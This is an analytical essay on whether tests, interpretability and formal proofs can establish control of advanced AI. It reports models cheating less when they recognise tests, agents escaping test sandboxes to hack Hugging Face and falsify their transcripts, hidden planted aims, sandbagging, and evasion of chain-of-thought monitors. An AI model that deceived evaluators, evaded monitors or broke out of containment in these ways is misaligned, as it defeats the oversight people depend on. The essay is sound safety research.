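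In those transcripts, noticing the test appears to have affected what the model did, which is a much stronger finding than that it noticed 43% of the tests. cheema's main complaint is that the report gives almost no indication of how. The model might have added a harmless remark, or it might have decided not to cheat. Readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect unless they know its direction and size.

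One way to measure the effect is to run the same test twice and change only the cue. peralice did this with Fable 5.2, using a task on which the model often took a forbidden shortcut. Without any hint, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

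This experiment covered only one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the work tentative. An outright announcement is also a much clearer cue than most tests contain. But if the result holds up, a test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five if the model recognised it this clearly. The contrast with Fable 5.1 is also worrying, because evaluators who had shown that Fable 5.1 behaved the same with or without the hint would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

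### When the test itself causes the harm

If a system fails one time in 1,000, then 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence that the true rate is lower. Because the trials may produce failures, evaluators must be able to withstand them. When the failure is a loss of control, they can do so only if the test environment contains the system.

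In July 2026, AI agents got out of the test environments in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. The company had assumed that these environments would keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions, shared what they found, and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face's servers, largely in search of answers to the test. The company calls the incident a "warning shot". A team at OpenAI had noticed unapproved communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

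Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents created.

The incident also weakens the statistical evidence. The rule of three applies only to independent trials, but agents that pass discoveries to one another are in some respects a single trial. Testing each agent in proper isolation would not have shown what they would do together either.

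### What tests can establish

Tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, because one failure shows that a failure can happen, while showing that it is rare takes thousands of clean trials. Evaluation awareness also weakens evidence of failure less than evidence of safety, since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will usually look safer than it is. But a model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and do something it wouldn't otherwise do, so evaluators should check whether a failure recurs in a more realistic setting. That doubt doesn't apply to what happened at Hugging Face, because the servers were real.

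Tests can also show whether a known problem has become less common. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. A drop that large is good evidence that behaviour changed on tasks like these, but weaker evidence of how often Astra would still fail. If there were 300 trials, a result of 0% would mean a failure rate below 1%, provided that Astra didn't treat the tests differently from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

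Tests are most reassuring when they show that a system lacks a dangerous ability. If a model can't find serious security flaws even when skilled people train it for the task, give it good tools and let it try for a long time, then it can't exploit such flaws in use either, so evaluators don't need to know whether it would behave well unobserved. But they have to try hard to bring out the ability, because a weak attempt could miss it. They also need some reason to think that the model isn't holding back. Researchers have trained language models to do badly on chosen tests while keeping their general ability, and a model that could do this undetected on its own initiative would undermine this kind of testing. This is much less of a concern for weak models.

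A claim of inability also covers only the ability that the evaluators tested, so a model's failures on a test can be less reassuring than they look. Before July 2026, none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, some of which may have no known solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents couldn't solve these tasks in the intended way, and while trying to get the answers by other means, they got into systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

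Evaluators could make almost no use of this kind of argument for a superintelligence, because it would by definition be better than people at finding security flaws and recognising tests. They could still argue that it lacked the means to do harm, for example because it had no connection to the outside world, but that would mean relying on barriers designed by people less capable than the system. Results from weaker models would help only if there were grounds for extrapolating from them, a question for a later section.

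## Can inspecting the inside of a model show what it will do?

Two AI systems that behave identically in every test, like the pair in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, must differ internally if they later behave differently. An inspector who could read that difference wouldn't have to wait for one of them to misbehave. Developers already have every weight and can record every intermediate number a model produces. Interpretability researchers work on the hard part, finding out what the numbers mean.

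### From activations to causes

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In a large model each list has thousands of entries, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space. To find a direction for "this is a test", a researcher can record activations on prompts about tests and on matching prompts about real users, average each set, and subtract one average from the other.

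A probe measures how far the activations point in such a direction. The simplest kind computes a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is the direction and b is a constant. Researchers usually choose w and b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, while leaving the model itself unchanged. If they don't know which concepts to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. They then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

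A probe may detect a concept that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers can check this by adding or subtracting the probe's direction while the model runs (called steering) and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this approach to explain why a model gives wrong answers to people who announce bad intentions. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, 129 two-option questions, and it got all of them right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the fall to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Features that detect harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. Turning down that single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the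 information needed to answer correctly must still have been in the network.

This is good evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour mostly reversed. But it concerns only one habit of a small model on two-option questions, and it leaves a little of that habit unexplained. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

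### What a claim of control would need

Suppose a developer inspects its model's internals and concludes that the model will always obey an order to stop. The developer's explanation of those internals would have to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually drives the behaviour. Steering can check this for a single feature, but richer explanations are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text. If the second copy succeeds, the text must carry much of the activation's information. However, the two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which words don't have the meaning a reader would expect. Nothing in the training explicitly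 rewards faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

The explanation would also have to be complete. An inspector who finds the mechanism that makes a model halt still has to show that nothing else in the network can override it. A complete explanation of deception may have to cover a lot. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that distinguished deceptive from honest answers, removed it, and repeated the search. They found about 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

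Finally, the explanation would have to hold after further training and in new situations. Further training can change the directions that a probe reads. New situations are a more basic problem because most of these methods analyse activations, which exist only for inputs that somebody has run. A mechanism that switches on only in rare circumstances may leave no trace in the activations recorded on other inputs. Its weights can be inspected, but somebody would have to recognise the mechanism from the weights alone. Inspection can therefore suffer from the same sampling problem as testing.

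### Why a silent lie detector proves little

Boxo and colleagues' probes for detecting deceptive arguments did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. The best were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. These results are impressive, but a monitor would need to be far more accurate. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive and the probe is right 90% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 90 of the deceptive replies and about 100,000 honest ones.

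It's also unclear exactly what such probes detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and points out that several presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. A system can deceive people without lying, for example by reporting only the tests that went well. It can also say false things without deceiving anyone, as in role-play, which the paper identifies as a source of failures.

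Newer work is more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes reading six layers of a model can detect sabotage and catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. But their training examples were again labelled by whether a statement was false, so a developer would still need evidence that they work on other kinds of deception.

A probe that detects no deception, like a passed test, is good evidence of honesty only if a deceptive system would probably have produced a different result. If a system deceives in a way that was missing from the probe's training examples, the probe may detect nothing almost as often as it does with an honest system. To find out whether this happens, evaluators need examples of the kind of deception they are worried about, and nobody has any from a superintelligence.

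*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) checks why a probe fails on new examples by training a fresh probe on half of them and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds, the information was in the model's activations and the old probe was using the wrong direction. The check requires labelled examples of the new deception, so it can explain a failure afterwards but can't rule one out in advance.

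### Searching for a planted aim

In auditing exercises, one group of researchers plants a hidden aim in a model and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In one, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how it was scored. In the other, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' behaviour couldn't tell which were deliberately underperforming.

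People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations displaying it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which made 56 models in all. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the behaviour.

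With only a chat window, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by having a helper model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that used the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models taught from documents with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. One tool steered the models towards honesty and cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

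Sometimes the investigator had the right clue and didn't use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming contests and their input and output formats, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator would probably do better. Better tools may also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators given their text descriptions of activations outperformed other investigators on a similar exercise.

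Even so, an audit with these success rates gives little reassurance when it finds nothing. On the hardest group of models, the investigator succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs across all the tools. If an audit misses a hidden aim 78% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result moves the odds that a model has no hidden aim from even to only about 1.3 to 1. At the best tool's overall success rate of 58%, the odds move to 2.4 to 1. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor doesn't. Brief extra training of this kind may also leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually over a model's whole training.

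### What developers have found in their own models

Interpretability has already helped with evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from recognising the tests, so they became useful again. Anthropic used this kind of steering again in its audits in early 2026, including for tests of deception. However, a model might represent "this is a test" along several directions, as Boxo and colleagues found for deception, and subtracting one would then leave the others.

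Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal things that its written reasoning omits. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of the model's internals. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, features for rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation were regularly active while the model was doing things it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. The active features are useful evidence about particular episodes, although a feature for concealment might also be active when concealment is only the topic. Finding no misaligned goals is weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean audit is.

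Anthropic also uses features to monitor training. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend). In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and says its probes can detect it in real time.

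Nobody seems to have had such tools in place for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. An inspector can repeat an experiment on a model as often as necessary only if the developer keeps the model available.

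### Reading the model's written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring chains of thought had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

But the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now old, but the hidden signs of concealment in Mythos Preview also suggest that written reasoning can be incomplete.

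A better argument for relying on written reasoning doesn't assume that the model is honest. A network performs only a limited number of steps before it produces the next word. If a dangerous plan takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor might see them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore says that developers must measure which dangerous things a model can do without writing anything down. The argument works only while the model is bad at reasoning silently, and models are getting better at it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

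This is partly why Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from most of the leading American laboratories, called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways for monitoring to fail. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, express it in a form nobody can follow, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. Omission is the worst because a better monitor cannot fix it. The paper also shows that developers can train models to reason more transparently, but it leaves open whether the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

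Such attempts are already happening. According to METR, as quoted by Henry, the agents in the July incident researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete" their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it examined had been successfully falsified in places, all on a small scale, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a 2026 research digest, also reports that training models on descriptions of chain-of-thought monitors led them to evade those monitors.

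### How much further could inspection go?

The field's most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer a whole network and check that it contained no deception. Two leading laboratories have moved away from this. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda, who leads the team, says sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. A year later Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of networks to doing work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

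Some researchers think the original goal may still be achievable. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, the individual units of the network, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, thinks better tools and newer models have made neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative directions of activity, counted separately) have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs.

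If Cammarata is right, inspectors have a much better starting point than most researchers believed. They would still have to explain how the parts work together. In a network with a million neurons, even 2% is 20,000 neurons, which is more than enough to contain a mechanism that overrides a stop order.

Unlike brain scientists, inspectors can record everything inside a model, rerun the same moment with one number changed, and have AI systems carry out thousands of experiments. People may also be able to learn new ideas from a system. Researchers extracted a strategic concept from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters who had been unable to solve the positions that depended on it. Chess makes this relatively easy, though, because people can check whether the new idea wins games. If AI systems analyze a superintelligence, people also have to trust those systems.

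Training can also make inspection tools less reliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. They can keep some probes out of training and use them only for a final check, but this protection weakens if they retrain the model every time it fails. Suppose a training method always produces deceptive models and the final probe independently catches 90% of them. A developer who keeps trying has a 65% chance of getting a deceptive model past the probe within ten attempts.

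## Can control be proved mathematically?

Tests and most ways of inspecting a model examine how it handles inputs that someone has run. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the ones nobody has thought of. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs about programs, in a form another program can check.

Suppose a program strips the minus sign from a number, and its specification is that the result is never negative. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which isn't negative. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is positive. There are no other cases, so the specification is proved for every number without running the program.

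On a real computer the program can still fail. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart in that range, and on most machines negating it returns the same negative number. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of hitting this input. The proof is correct for ideal whole numbers, but the computer's numbers behave slightly differently. An engineer who builds 32-bit arithmetic into the proof will find the exception immediately. Much of the argument over proving AI safe is about similar mismatches between a proof and the real system, on a far larger scale.

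Checking a proof is routine, even if finding it took years. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker of only 300 lines that can handle essentially all of mainstream mathematics. People could therefore rely on a proof even from a deceptive superintelligence, as long as they trusted the checker and understood exactly what had been proved.

### The case for accepting nothing less

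Tegmark and his co-author Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can. In their plan, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, but the finished system would generally not be a neural network, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. AI tools would turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached, known as proof-carrying code. Chips would block any code that lacked a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without one.

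The conversion step already works on a small scale. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated tool that converted a network trained to add numbers into Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. The speaker calls this a toy example, and nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model.

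Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof of safety is enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof of its safety exists, then some way of violating safety must exist, and a powerful enough AGI may well find it.

The last step is the weak one. Nobody can prove that a thief will never open a lock with a random 128-bit key, because the thief might guess it. But the chance is about one in 3 × 10³⁸ per guess, and being more intelligent doesn't help anyone guess a random number. So a system can be safe enough for any practical purpose without an absolute proof of safety. The argument also covers only proofs that don't exist, not proofs that exist but haven't been found yet. Tegmark and Omohundro do establish that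 a capable adversary will search for flaws much harder than any tester, so a long record without trouble is less reassuring for such a system than for a bridge.

They put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with easier goals, such as building computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials.

### World model, specification and verifier

A year later Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, to describe a more flexible approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee made from a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

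The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker kind, an estimate that would converge on a correct limit if the computer ran for long enough. Such an estimate may be wrong at any given moment, because the calculation may not yet have covered a whole class of bad outcomes.

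"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models run from having none, through learned simulators that nobody can read, to causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest grade of specification would capture everything that people might want in every context. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the scale for verifiers.

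### A drone that cannot leave its field

Suppose an AI flies a drone that must stay inside a fenced field. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only the drone's motion straight towards one fence.

The world model describes how the drone moves. Its motors can change its speed by up to 4 metres per second every second, and the wind can add or subtract up to 1. Even in the worst wind, the drone can therefore slow down by 3 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v metres per second it can stop within v²/6 metres. The specification is that the drone's distance from the fence stays above zero.

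The verifier examines a small program between the AI and the motors, often called a gatekeeper, and doesn't have to examine the AI itself. Every half second, the AI requests an acceleration. The gatekeeper calculates where the drone would be half a second later in the worst wind and whether it could still stop before the fence. If it could, the gatekeeper passes the request on; otherwise, it applies the brakes.

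Say the drone is flying at 12 metres per second and the AI asks to speed up by 2 metres per second every second. A tailwind could raise that to 3. After half a second, the drone would then be flying at 13.5 metres per second and would have covered 6.375 metres. Stopping from that speed takes up to 13.5²/6 = 30.375 metres more, so the gatekeeper grants the request only if the fence is more than 36.75 metres away.

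The proof is by induction. The drone starts from a position where it can stop in time. During each half second, either the gatekeeper has checked that the drone will still be able to stop afterwards, or the drone is braking, which also leaves it able to stop. So it can always stop in time and never reaches the fence.

This proof assumes nothing about the AI. The drone would still stop even if the AI were a network with a trillion weights that nobody understands and it were trying to hit the fence. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, recommends designs of this kind, in which a simple backup controller can always recover the situation. Ammann thinks they also suit power grids and supply chains. For a grid, the world model would describe power flows, and the specification would limit the frequency and the load on each line.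 The backup controller might disconnect some customers before a line overloaded.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. A gust stronger than the model allows, a faulty position reading or a failed motor could send the drone over the fence. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

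(1 − ε)ⁿ

An hour of flight has 7,200 half-second steps. If ε is one in a million, the drone has at least a 99.3% chance of staying safe for that hour. Over 1,000 hours, that lower bound falls to 0.07%, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual chance may be higher, because a strong gust does no harm when the fence is far away. Raising the bound to 99% for 1,000 hours would require an ε of about 1.4 in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 hours of observation without a single error in the model.

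Engineers therefore still have to test, but the testing is more manageable because it covers wind, sensors and motors, which behave the same whether or not anyone is measuring them. For wind, they have decades of records. They can also run a monitor that compares the real flight with the model's predictions and lands the drone when the two diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the approach who commented on Ammann's essay, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people had a real guarantee. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, but a proof that depends on a world model is still useful as long as somebody keeps checking the model.

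### Trying the same with "do not disempower humanity"

For a superintelligence that advises governments and runs companies, the instruction "do not disempower humanity" would take the place of the fence in the drone example. The gatekeeper would have to check every action against that instruction, so somebody would have to write it as a formula.

One possible definition of control is that a named group of officials can always stop the system within a minute. This is precise and worth having, but a system could satisfy it while persuading the officials never to use their power. Another is that officials must approve every government decision, but they might approve whatever the system drafted because they no longer understood enough to object. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, using "harm" as their example. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in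 normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. A much stricter rule, such as forbidding the system to influence the outside world at all, avoids this problem but also rules out nearly everything useful.

The world model is at least as hard. The drone's model was reliable because it allowed for every wind up to a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But if the set includes everything people are physically able to do, it includes handing the AI control of the army in response to a weather forecast, so no action would pass the check. If the set is smaller, the modeller is claiming that people will never do certain things whatever the system tells them, and a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to prove the modeller wrong.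 Nobody knows a limit for persuasion like the one engineers can find for wind.

Ammann offers a partial answer, which is to have the verifier prove that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, so it has at most one bit of influence and can't hide a message in its choice of answer. This might work for a mathematical problem with a single right answer. But there are many acceptable ways to write an energy policy or a piece of software, and a specification strict enough to leave only one would have to settle almost every detail in advance. Ammann also mentions a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry, which is easier to achieve but gives weaker protection.

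Ammann says in the essay that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It is also meant for AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by thought and simulation alone. A superintelligence probably could do this, since physics is a cognitive task.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when explaining why it matters. I think this is the strongest criticism. Ammann replies that many narrow applications add up, particularly if they protect power grids and computer networks from uncontrolled AI systems. That would usefully limit the damage from a loss of control, but it isn't evidence that anyone controls the system in question.

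A dispute about DNA shows how a narrower specification can make a proof feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replies that this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro says that the 2023 proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers could plausibly do that, but the proof would involve no biology, so its value for safety would depend entirely on whether the board had chosen well.

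### What engineers have verified

The best evidence that formal verification works against intelligent opponents comes from HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking ordinary vehicles, with full access to their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In one attack they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

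Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of code. They proved that the software can't misuse memory in the ways hackers commonly exploit, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually take effect on the motors. The hackers got another six weeks, again with the source code, and failed to break in.

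This is impressive because the attackers were trying to find a failure and knew everything about the design. Fisher and colleagues explicitly assumed that the hardware worked correctly, excluded attackers who could touch the quadcopter, and noted that jamming could stop messages from arriving. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so such exclusions matter in practice. The proofs also concerned who could give the quadcopter orders and did not establish whether those orders were wise.

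None of the quadcopter's verified software was a large neural network, which is harder to verify. A common kind of neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. A verifier may have to check both cases for every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating the range of each neuron's output, but this loses information about how the outputs are related. For example, if two neurons both output x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will calculate that it lies between −1 and 1. In a deep network such errors can accumulate until the verifier can't rule anything out.

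In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to verify properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Later verifiers can handle networks with millions of weights, but usually for narrow properties, such as that slightly changing an image's pixels doesn't change the label the network gives it. Some language models have around a trillion weights. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of such models completely intractable to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to verify a gatekeeper instead.

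Even a verifier that could handle a trillion weights would only show which outputs follow from which inputs. Whether an output harms anyone depends on its effects in the world, so the verifier would also need a world model to rule out harm.

### As proofs get cheaper

For decades the main obstacle to formal verification was the expert labour it required, which was enormous even for a small operating system. In early 2025 Ammann noted that AI programs' success rate on a set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Software like the quadcopter's should therefore come to take much less labour to verify.

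Making proofs easy to produce doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a firewall and prove that it never lets a malicious message through. A firewall that blocks all messages meets this specification. People would notice that flaw within minutes, but a similar gap in a specification of 10,000 lines could go unnoticed, and an AI that is good at finding proofs would also be good at finding programs that satisfy the wording but not the intent. AI tools can help by generating odd cases that satisfy a draft specification, so that people can check whether they meant to allow them. But for a goal like preserving human power, people may disagree or not know.

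### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI, originally directed by David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA intended it to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. One strand would develop the mathematical tools, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply them.

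In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second strand, shortly before applications for its next phase were due. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Specially trained systems no longer seemed worth paying for, because commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the funding.

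Ammann, who had since become the programme's director, set out a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for the cancelled strand to the mathematical tools. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme is due to end in late 2027.

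The cancellation is only weak evidence against formal verification, since it happened because AI was becoming good at the work sooner than expected. The change of aim matters more for a conditional ban, because the programme set out to show governments how powerful AI could operate under proof and now mainly aims to protect other things from AI. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will stay "reasonably steerable" through 2030. The tools are supposed to work without blind trust in AI, but how much AI can help still depends on how reliable it is.

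Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Outsiders also need reason to believe that a proof applies to the system they are inspecting. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, but inspectors would still have to trust that the chips were running that program.

### Is proof impossible in principle?

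Some researchers think mathematics rules out a proof of control, however much progress is made. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a given program would harm people. For any program T, we could build a new program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful once T has finished. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so the procedure could determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no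 procedure can do that, so the harm-detecting procedure can't exist either.

The proof is correct, but nobody needs the kind of containment it rules out. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping every possible program that would do harm and allowing every one that wouldn't. A gatekeeper that sometimes blocks harmless actions doesn't fit this definition. The drone's gatekeeper brakes whenever it can't verify that a request is safe, and its safety proof holds even if nobody could predict the behaviour of the program requesting accelerations.

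Undecidability also doesn't prevent people from proving things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs of one type that researchers believed would run forever, though no one had been able to prove it. No algorithm can settle every case of that kind, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining programs of that size with a computer-checked proof. Those programs happened to be difficult, whereas developers can choose programs that are easy to reason about, or reject any that come without a proof.

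Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty, because it would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world. This is a serious point about how much usefulness people would have to give up, but their theorem doesn't address that question.

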